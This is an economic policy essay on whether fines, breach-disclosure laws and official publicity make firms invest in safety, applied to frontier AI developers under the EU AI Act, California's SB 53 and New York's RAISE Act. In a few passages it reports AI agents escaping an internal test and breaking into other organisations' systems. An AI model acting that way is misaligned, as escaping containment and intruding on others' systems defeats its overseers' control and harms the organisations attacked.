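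If anything, the British evidence suggests that a higher maximum fine does more than an easier trigger. The number of fines fell after the 2018 law, while cybersecurity hiring in exposed industries kept rising. For most of 2019 and 2020, firms were responding to proposed fines that nobody had paid. In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel company Marriott £99 million over data breaches, but it did not set the final amounts, £20 million and £18.4 million, until October 2020. Becker's cheap method of deterrence, in which the state catches few offenders and fines them heavily, apparently worked for a while on firms that had the money to pay. It is less certain that the effect will last. The ICO took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than the year before, although more of them concerned private firms and security failings, according to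 Slaughter and May's *Cyber enforcement* (2026).

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022), by contrast, used speed camera records of more than a million cars and found that receiving a ticket reduced a driver's speeding by about a third. The effect lasted at least two years, and a higher fine made little further difference. A ticket shows a driver that the camera works, but large firms already know about the regulator from their lawyers, so they may respond more to the size of a possible fine than to the experience of paying one.

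The two findings are compatible if a fine must first be large and likely enough to be worth avoiding. What triggers the fine then determines what the firm spends money on to avoid it. The largest British data protection fines usually follow a breach, so a firm that wants to avoid them has a reason to hire people who can prevent breaches.

### When a firm treats a fine as a price

A fine that is too small can increase the behaviour it penalises. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In the fifth week, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such change at the four centres that never charged a fine.

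One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that they hadn't known how the centre would react to lateness, and they learned from the fine that they would face nothing worse than a 10-shekel charge.

Neither explanation applies easily to a frontier developer. In Becker's theory, every fine is a price, and a company with a legal department has probably worked out the cost of a breach before anyone fines it. The fine in Haifa was less than 1 percent of the monthly fee and did not rise for parents who were late every day. Parents who paid it faced no further consequences, whereas a developer that pays a fine still faces bad publicity, lawsuits and a regulator that may demand more next time.

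The analogy works better for the people inside the firm. An engineer may think it wrong to skip a test that the company has promised to run. If the legal department then says the fine for skipping it is at most $1 million, the fine becomes one more expense to weigh against a launch date. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at AI companies.

A developer that pays a price equal to the harm it does will buy the right amount of safety, as it did under full strict liability in the worked example. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter argued that the state should charge a price when it can measure the harm but doesn't know which precautions are best. When it knows what conduct it wants but can't measure the harm, it should set a standard and punish anyone who falls short, with a penalty well above the cost of complying. The penalty then doesn't have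 to match the harm, because firms will comply to avoid it. A penalty below the cost of complying neither charges firms accurately for the harm they do nor gives them enough reason to comply.

### What AI developers can be fined

Three sets of fines matter most to frontier developers in December 2026. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law passed in Illinois. The last row of the table shows how long a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine.

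| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties for the most capable models | Test them, assess and reduce severe risks, secure them, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents | Much the same as SB 53 |
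| Who seeks the fine | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Time to earn it | 11 days | 26 minutes | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |

The $20 billion figure is conservative. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed that level. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue near $20 billion in the spring, and both companies have grown since. If revenue has doubled to $40 billion, the developer earns $1 million in 13 minutes, while 3 percent of a year's turnover is always 11 days of that year's revenue. However, the EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous financial year's turnover, so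 for a developer that tripled its revenue in a year, the maximum is only about 1 percent of its current annual revenue.

The American maximums are also small compared with the harm those laws are meant to prevent. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 concerns risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If a developer violates its framework and raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected harm rises by $10 million. That is ten times the largest fine for one violation, and the expected fine is lower still unless the state is certain to catch the developer and win.

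A fine under SB 53 can still matter because publicity and lawsuits may come with it, and fines for several violations can add up. Yet OpenAI does not seem to find the law very threatening. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI may sincerely want better rules, or it may expect tougher ones to burden its competitors more.

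### The first European information requests

In Europe, a developer can be fined without having done anything dangerous. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information, or giving a misleading answer, is itself an offence. Fines for these offences mainly encourage developers to keep records and employ people who can find them, since a developer cannot explain how it evaluated a model if nobody wrote it down.

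The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", and that developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), counts more than 30 recipients and describes separate inquiries into safety and copyright.

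The EU AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, which gave both companies an immediate reason to collect evidence on all three. However, the companies could answer questions about monitoring without improving it.

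Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, probably because its duties for general-purpose models are triggered when a company places a model on the European market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. If the Act covers only models on the market, even a fine of $600 million gives a developer no direct reason to make its internal tests safer. SB 53 explicitly covers risks from developing and using a model inside the company, but its fine is 600 times smaller.

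The Commission also has a stronger sanction than fines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A developer that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe would lose as much from four months without that market as from the maximum fine.

### Fining developers for breaking their own rules

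SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. The law lists topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer, so legislators don't have to write technical standards for a technology that changes every few months. Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for not being prescriptive. But this approach also lets firms choose which commitments they can be fined for breaking.

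Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise to run a test on every new model, and each test costs $5 million. It can make no promise, which costs nothing. It can make the promise and keep it, for $5 million, or break it, which costs at most $1 million under SB 53 and less on average if the state might not notice. That fine is too small to make the developer keep the promise. If the fine were $600 million and the state caught half of all violations, breaking the promise would cost $300 million on average, so a developer that made the promise would keep it. But it would still save $5 million per model by not making the promise at all.

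A larger fine therefore makes developers more likely to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them more reason to promise less in them. A developer that already plans to run the test gives up only the freedom to stop, so it may well include the promise, especially if customers or regulators want to see it. We should expect frameworks to describe what firms already do more often than they commit firms to anything new.

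The documents OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for these laws fit this expectation. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. It was much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and defined risk levels without tying them to binding safeguards. OpenAI also keeps its legal and voluntary documents separate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet baseline legal requirements, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further.

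OpenAI had a recent reason to separate its Preparedness Framework from its framework under California law. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework seemed to require. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Three months later OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under California law. A breach of the Preparedness Framework now looks less likely to count as a breach of SB 53. But OpenAI also needed a document for the EU, so the February dispute may not be why it wrote the new framework.

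These companies don't necessarily do less for safety as a result. A developer can write little for the regulator and still follow its fuller voluntary policy, but it faces no legal penalty if it stops.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a further allegation in September, about whether OpenAI follows even the framework it wrote for the law. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It describes how to rate a model's danger on tiers from one to three. OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any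 of them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said it had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

This answer is fairly good for cyberattacks. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and a reader can work out that this corresponds to the third tier. OpenAI also committed to less in the document than the accusation implies. It says it will use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never defined any for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area, so it had no tier to publish for that risk.

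Loss of control is a harder case for OpenAI. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk, so OpenAI cannot point to a result there. It can point to its work on AI self-improvement, which covers part of the subject. But in the newer document, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 separately requires developers to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed the risk and published nothing, it seems to have broken a clear promise. If it did not assess the risk, the failure is more serious, because its own agents had just escaped from a test.

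No court has decided the matter. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, but the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) links it to the investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models. It mentions the industry's compliance with California law only as something the department continues to monitor.

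The maximum fine would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately, with four kinds of risk for each release. At $20 billion a year, $12 million is a little over five hours of revenue. Publishing the tiers would have cost almost nothing if OpenAI had already done the work, so it probably did not leave them out to save money. More likely, nobody with authority over a launch was responsible for checking the new document. A fine this small gives a company little reason to assign that responsibility.

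Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws, and treats how detailed frameworks should be as a choice California still has to make. More detail would make it easier to tell whether a developer had kept its promises. An outside auditor would help less while the promises are vague. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

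Europe lets developers leave less out of their frameworks. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act, and the code specifies the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's document and much of what a framework must contain. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. Some of the firmest promises in OpenAI's document apply only to Europe. For example, OpenAI promises to draw up and carry out a repair plan if it finds that it has departed from the code, but it makes no similar promise for California. Europe's minimum requirements for content probably explain much of the difference, but its fine is also hundreds of times larger, so we can't tell from OpenAI's document which mattered more.

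## What breach disclosure and official publicity did to staffing and controls

Before an authority can fine a firm, it has to investigate and prove a violation. A disclosure law requires less work from the state, because the firm must announce the incident itself and the punishment is left to whoever hears about it. Disclosure raises spending on safety only if customers, investors or workers react in a way that costs the firm money, and managers come to expect that cost and spend money to avoid it. The studies that test this concern data breaches and unsafe workplaces.

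California's breach notification law dates from September 2002, and by 2018 every other state had followed. According to Murciano-Goroff, the legislators meant to shame firms that had poor security. They also had a personal grievance, because while the bill was before them, someone hacked a state data centre that held sensitive information about legislators, and its managers did not tell those affected for two months. The bill then passed with no votes against it.

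A law cannot make a firm announce a breach it has not noticed. Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, seems to have learned that card details had been stolen from it at the same time as its customers, when the journalist Brian Krebs reported the theft on 2 September 2014. Thieves had been taking the details for months by then.

### Customers mostly stayed

The Home Depot breach is a good test of whether customers punish a careless firm. The thieves took 56 million card numbers, more than in any earlier retail breach. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) obtained data on the debit card purchases that one large bank had processed at 302 of the chain's stores over 20 weeks, the last 11 beginning with the week the news broke.

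The researchers compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen further where a Lowe's was close by. The researchers could not compare breached stores with unbreached ones because the theft affected the whole chain. They also could not use stores belonging to Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, because those stores would gain any customers that Home Depot lost.

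The estimated difference was close to zero for both sales and visits. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 16 percent, but the figures for visits make a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who stayed away from every store equally, for example by putting off a new kitchen.

Home Depot's managers do not seem to have expected the breach to drive customers away. When the company warned investors about the costs of the breach on 18 September, it listed liabilities, lawsuits and repairs, but not lost sales. Managers who expect lawsuits but not lost sales have a reason to spend on lawyers as well as on security.

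Hydari and colleagues conclude that notification laws may be ineffective, because the laws are supposed to work mainly by making firms fear lost revenue. Evidence from one retailer is too limited to support that conclusion. The laws also work through the courts, since a customer who receives a notice learns that there is someone to sue. None of the studies of these laws fully separates the effect of publicity from the effect of liability.

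Other evidence on customers is similar but less stark. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of a retailer that sold through several channels, such as shops and a website, and had a breach in one of them. Customers spent less in the breached channel, but many moved to another channel of the same retailer, and the effect faded. Bana and colleagues cite a survey in which 11 percent of respondents stopped dealing with a firm after a breach. They also cite research that found only a short-lived drop in use of a matchmaking site after a breach, even though the breach could have badly embarrassed users. Staying with a breached firm may be rational, because shoppers can't see how well any store protects their card data and so have little reason to think a competitor is safer.

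### What investors noticed

A review of 45 studies, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, found that share prices fell significantly after a breach in about three-quarters of cases. Another review, cited by Bana and colleagues, found that the average loss was only 0.3 percent, apart from a few catastrophes, and that such effects faded within days. The two findings can both be right, since price falls can be common but small.

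In the worked example, publicity led to safety spending only if it cost the developer more than $200 million per accident. A 0.3 percent fall in share price exceeds that amount only at a company worth more than about $67 billion. If the price recovers within days, a manager may ignore the loss.

Media attention strongly affects how much market value a firm loses after disclosing a breach. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), discussed by Bana and colleagues, estimated that an announcement normally cost the median firm in their sample $347 million, but only $85 million on a day with unusually heavy other news. Both losses are well above 0.3 percent of market value for all but the largest companies, so the studies evidently disagree about the size of the effect. But if a firm can avoid three-quarters of the loss by choosing when to announce, it has a cheaper option than improving its security.

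In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, adopted a rule requiring them to promptly disclose, on a public form called an 8-K, any cybersecurity incident that matters to investors. They must also describe in each annual report how they manage cybersecurity risk and who is responsible for it.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the first annual descriptions from 3,440 companies. The median company wrote 29 sentences for the new section and had 26 sentences on cybersecurity in its older risk section, compared with 25 the year before, so companies had not simply moved old text. About three-quarters of the new text covered procedures for handling risk, board oversight and the role of managers, which companies had barely discussed before.

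Larger companies generally wrote more. Companies that had suffered a cyberattack, or had reported weaknesses in their computer controls, showed no detectable difference from others in the length or detail of what they wrote. This is a poor sign if the text is supposed to help readers tell careful companies from careless ones, but vagueness can also be a sensible precaution because details may help hackers.

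Investors barely reacted to the new cybersecurity section. In the three days around each of 1,204 filings that did not coincide with an earnings announcement, neither share prices nor trading volume moved more when the section was longer or more specific. Analysts did not ask American companies noticeably more about cybersecurity on earnings calls, compared with foreign companies outside the rule. A test of how often people downloaded the filings also found no difference, but only 11 of the filings in it had added a cybersecurity section, so it was very unlikely to detect an effect.

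Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*, a summary of the study, says the rule's main benefits are internal, because it has increased documentation and made the risks more visible to senior managers. This could build safety capacity, since a company that has to record who is responsible for a risk may discover that nobody is. However, the evidence for these benefits is weak, as it comes largely from interviews with four industry experts, who also thought that companies had written the published descriptions mainly to comply with the rule.

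Investors do respond to cybersecurity news when it reports an actual incident at a particular company. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, found that companies disclosed breaches far more quickly after the rule. It also found that share prices reacted more strongly to an 8-K than to other breach announcements, even after allowing for how serious the incident was.

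A warning can become less informative when every company has to give it. Before the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, few companies mentioned the risk in their annual reports, and those that did were more likely to suffer an incident later. After the guidance, according to research that Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite, mentions became common and predicted incidents less well.

### Whom breached firms tried to hire

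If customers and investors react so little, we should expect breached firms to do little too. Bana and colleagues tested this with their database of job postings. They compared 1,435 American firms that had announced a breach with 87,628 that had not, over the six months before and after each firm's first breach. The table gives the change in the probability that a breached firm advertised at least one job of each type in a given month, relative to the other firms.

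| | Cybersecurity jobs | Legal and public relations jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches, six months after | +2.1 points | +2.1 points |
| First three months | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Next three months | +3.4 | +4.0 |
| Hacking and card fraud only | +3.6 | A smaller rise |
| Lost devices and paper records only | No effect | No effect |
| Heavy media attention | +6.6 | No clear effect |
| Heavy search traffic | +6.0 | No clear effect |

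The average response was small. Breached firms advertised a cybersecurity job in about one month in four, so a rise of 2.1 percentage points is an increase of roughly 8 percent. Bana and colleagues estimate in the version published in 2024 that a breached firm was willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on combined wages for cybersecurity, legal and public relations staff. That would pay for about one employee on a modest salary.

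The comparison with lost devices and paper records is a placebo test, a check on cases where the supposed cause should have no effect. A security analyst can do little about a box of files left on a train. If breached firms had been hiring more people for an unrelated reason, such as rapid growth, the increase should have appeared after these incidents too. It didn't, and breached firms did not advertise more jobs of other kinds either, so digital breaches probably caused the extra hiring.

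Publicity may not have caused the change in hiring, since a firm that finds hackers in its network has good reason to hire a security analyst even if nobody else hears about them. Every breach in the data had become public, so the researchers had no secret breaches for comparison. The best evidence on publicity comes from comparing breaches that drew heavy attention with those that drew little. After breaches with little attention, firms increased both kinds of hiring slightly, while heavy attention shifted hiring towards security.

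Attention is not random, and journalists may prefer breaches that reveal the worst security, which also need the most repair. Bana and colleagues partly address this problem. When the 21 breaches that exposed more than a million records are excluded, the number of records exposed had almost no relation to the amount of coverage. The researchers also measured attention as an increase over the firm's usual level, so the result does not just reflect the firms' fame. News coverage and search traffic were only weakly related, yet both measures produced nearly the same result. The researchers still call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

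It is surprising that firms with the most visible breaches did not hire extra legal and public relations staff, since they had the most to explain. Instead of advertising jobs, they may have used public relations agencies and outside law firms, which can also run the investigation. The shift towards security may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

Breached firms advertised more jobs for security analysts, systems analysts, and people to run databases and networks, but not for network architects, who design systems. Bana and colleagues take this to mean that firms invested more in detecting attacks than in preventing them. Nearly all the response came from service industries, where firms hold sensitive data about individuals. Manufacturers and builders showed no response, although few of them were among the breached firms.

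### Whether notification laws improved controls

A breach forces the firm that suffered it to act, but a notification law is supposed to make firms improve their security before they have a breach to announce. Murciano-Goroff tested whether California's law led firms to improve their web server software. He used businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, and left out the neighbouring states, so that the law would be unlikely to affect the firms he studied outside California.

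After the law, Californian firms' server software, which averaged 19 months old, was about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been. The estimated improvement was between 1.7 and 2.7 percent, depending on the treatment of firms that hid their version number. Firms with more than 250 employees improved by roughly 7 to 8 percent, or about six weeks at most. There was no clear effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but the data for those firms showed only major upgrades, not routine security updates.

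A few days could matter if hackers were exploiting a new flaw, but the average gain in security was probably tiny. In Murciano-Goroff's data from later years, doubling the age of the software went with about 12 percent higher odds of a publicly reported hack. At that rate, software that was 2 percent newer would have about 0.3 percent lower odds. Firms that updated sooner may have improved other controls too, so this estimate may understate the law's full effect.

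The details of a disclosure law can matter more than whether a state has one. Many states exempt a firm from notifying anyone if the stolen data were encrypted, or scrambled so that a thief cannot read them. Miller and Tucker (2011), cited by Murciano-Goroff, found that hospitals encrypted more of their data where the law had such an exemption. In this case, the control that let hospitals avoid announcing a breach also protected patients.

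*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a stronger result. It used differences in when states passed their laws, and found that firms suffered significantly fewer breaches once a law applied to them. The fall was larger among firms that relied on sensitive customer data or had more digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT backgrounds and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. The study presents these changes only as possible explanations for the fall in breaches.

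By contrast, Greenwood and Vaaler (2021) detected no fall in the number or size of breaches in their study of state notification laws, according to Bana and colleagues. The disagreement matters because both studies tested whether the laws made data safer, which job postings and software versions cannot show directly.

One possible reason is that a notification law changes the records that researchers count. Suppose firms in a state suffer 100 breaches a year, of which 40 become public. After the state passes a law, firms improve and suffer only 80, but announce 56 of them. The recorded number has risen by 40 percent although the real number has fallen by 20 percent. A study that did not fully correct for this could find no benefit from a law that worked. For the same reason, a recorded fall is stronger evidence of a real one, unless the law also led firms to look less hard for breaches.

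The results also depend on which firms are studied. A national retailer already had to obey California's law, so a law passed years later in its home state may have changed little. The local businesses Murciano-Goroff studied avoid this problem, but a restaurant has less data to lose than an insurer and so less reason to respond. The average effect across all firms could easily be close to zero even if large firms with sensitive data improved.

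A modest real effect, concentrated in those firms, seems the most likely explanation for all these results. It would also fit Romanosky and colleagues' (2011) finding that notification laws reduced identity theft by about 6 percent, though some of that reduction probably came from customers who watched their bank accounts more closely after receiving a notice.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

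The strongest evidence for the effect of publicity comes from press releases about workplace safety fines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers for hazards. In April 2009 it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release describing the plant's missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

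The following month, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. It did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to argue a penalty down to just below it.

The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise its case. Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same industry and area as these factories, and compared what inspectors later found around factories just above the cutoff with what they found around those just below it. If publicity had no effect, the results should have been similar.

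OSHA did not strictly follow its rule of issuing press releases for penalties above a cutoff. Johnson's *Online Appendix* shows that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points among the cases used to study the nearest neighbours. Later inspections within 5 kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average when the first penalty was above the cutoff. Since only about a quarter of those cases had a press release because of the cutoff, the effect of each release must have been about four times as large. That is 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73 percent fall from the usual 2.3.

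That number has a wide margin of error, and the fall could have been as small as 0.4 violations, or about a fifth. The effect weakened with distance. It was about 30 percent across all workplaces within 50 kilometres, an estimate based on far more inspections. The effect showed no clear sign of fading over three years.

Publicity apparently improved compliance more than inspecting neighbouring workplaces would have. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* found almost the same effect on close neighbours but gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections, so the conversion depends heavily on its assumptions.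 Even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release, and OSHA and its state counterparts can visit less than 1 percent of workplaces in a year.

After a press release, nearby workplaces also had fewer inspections triggered by a death or other serious accident, which employers could not have achieved just by tidying their records. Johnson did not measure spending or staff, so the study does not show whether employers hired safety managers, trained workers or bought guardrails.

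### Why the neighbours responded

An employer who reads about a neighbour's fine may just learn that inspectors are active and what they look for. To test whether employers were learning OSHA's priorities, Johnson separated the kinds of violation named in the original case from all others. Each group fell by 0.22 violations per inspection, which suggests that employers were making their workplaces safer in general. But the named kinds had been less common to begin with, so they fell by 25 percent and the others by 15 percent. Employers may therefore also have learned something about OSHA's priorities.

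Johnson's preferred explanation is that employers feared how their own workers would react. Workers often don't know how dangerous their jobs are, and earlier research found that when they learned about hazards, they wanted higher pay and became more likely to quit. They can use bad publicity to bargain, especially if a union can organise them.

The results fit this explanation well. In counties where unions had been relatively strong, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres, while the estimated effect was zero where unions had been weak. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers covered by a union contract avoid paying for it. In areas with strong unions, even workplaces without a union improved, perhaps because their workers could threaten to form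 one or to leave for a better employer.

Johnson could not assign unions at random, and areas with strong unions differ from other areas in many ways. They may have more heavy industry or more newspapers willing to cover labour disputes. The contrast between areas with strong and weak unions is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison around the cutoff, though it is hard to think of another explanation for the lack of any effect where unions were weak.

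Employers can also fear losing business customers. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. It also quotes Johnson as saying that a former head of OSHA had heard from company lawyers that their clients worried more about a press release than about the fine. That account is third-hand, but the fine for a serious hazard was often small compared with the loss of a large customer.

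### When publicity changes what firms do

These studies suggest that who hears the news matters more than how many people hear it. Home Depot's breach affected tens of millions of cardholders, but they had little power over the company and no obviously safer place to shop. A press release in a small-town newspaper reached workers who could organise and, in at least one case, a customer that could cancel a large contract. A frontier developer's researchers have similar leverage because they can leave for a rival, and its business customers can switch to another model, but people harmed by an AI system often have neither option.

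This audience also has to notice the news. Johnson found that OSHA's press releases had larger effects where the main newspaper was small, and small papers were more likely to print them. Breached firms shifted their hiring towards security only when coverage was heavy. Most breach laws give firms some choice over when to announce a breach, so a firm can try to hide the announcement on a busy news day. An official who chooses when to publish can prevent this.

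Publicity works better when it reports a specific failure than when it describes companies' procedures in general. OSHA's releases named an employer, listed the hazards an inspector had found and gave the penalty. An 8-K reports a particular breach. The annual descriptions under the SEC rule cover every company's procedures, whether or not they work, so readers learn little about which companies to avoid. Publicity also has less effect when it is common. OSHA issued releases only for the worst cases, while Americans have received notices of thousands of breaches and may well have stopped reading them.

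Publicity can improve a whole industry only if other firms recognise the fault as one they might have. A factory manager who reads about missing guardrails can check for the same problem in his own plant. A breach notice tells customers which of their data a thief may have, but usually gives other firms little help in finding the same weakness. This may be why the breach studies find clearer effects at firms that suffered a breach than at firms that only feared one. With OSHA's press releases, by contrast, the evidence of improvement is stronger for neighbouring workplaces than for the publicised ones. The improvement at the publicised workplaces is no longer clear once Johnson leaves out inspections prompted by complaints and accidents.

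For publicity to work, the firm also has to know how to fix the problem. Employers have known for a century how to guard a machine, and an inspector can see whether they have done it. A firm under pressure to fix something that nobody fully understands may do whatever looks most like a repair, because neither the firm nor its audience can tell whether the repair is real. Publicity is therefore likely to work better on an AI developer that left a known flaw unrepaired than on one whose model behaves in ways its engineers cannot explain.

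## What frontier developers built under public commitments and exposure

A developer's promises can also give the public a standard to judge it by. If a company has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities, a journalist who finds an untested one can quote the promise without having to prove that skipping the test was dangerous or illegal. The company then looks dishonest as well as careless, which may matter a good deal to its staff and customers.

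Public commitments only work if outsiders can check whether a developer kept them, and a promise to "invest in security" is so vague that it is almost impossible to break. A voluntary promise may still have legal force, because a state can treat breaking it as deception, as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

### From promises to laws

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have experts test their models before release and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

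*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what the 16 companies had made public against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

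These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well scores zero if it doesn't disclose how, even though keeping security measures private can be sensible. The scores also can't cover what outsiders can't see. OpenAI had the highest score, and a year later its agents broke out of an internal test.

The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks published by then against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every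 criterion would have scored 52 percent, so most could have done much better by copying one another. The study graded only the documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework.

The best-known ranking also tries to cover conduct. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence on about three dozen indicators, partly through a company questionnaire, and a panel of experts grades the companies on it. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. No company got above a D for preparing for AI that people might lose control of. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement, so the companies' order is probably more informative than their exact grades.

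California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since made part of this compulsory, but they left gaps. California said that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's main AI safety law therefore apparently did not require the developer involved to report the most serious publicly known failure of a developer's internal controls that year.

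Companies still make voluntary promises alongside the laws. In September 2026, President Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework for AI companies to regulate themselves, with controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary citing MIT Technology Review, Trump called the framework "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it, and Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework".

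### The promise of 20 percent

Most of these commitments concern procedures, but in July 2023 OpenAI promised resources, which should be easier to check. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to a new "superalignment" team. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend, and the team was to work out how to do this for systems far more capable than humans. Computing power is scarce at every developer, so keeping the promise would mean leaving less of it for products.

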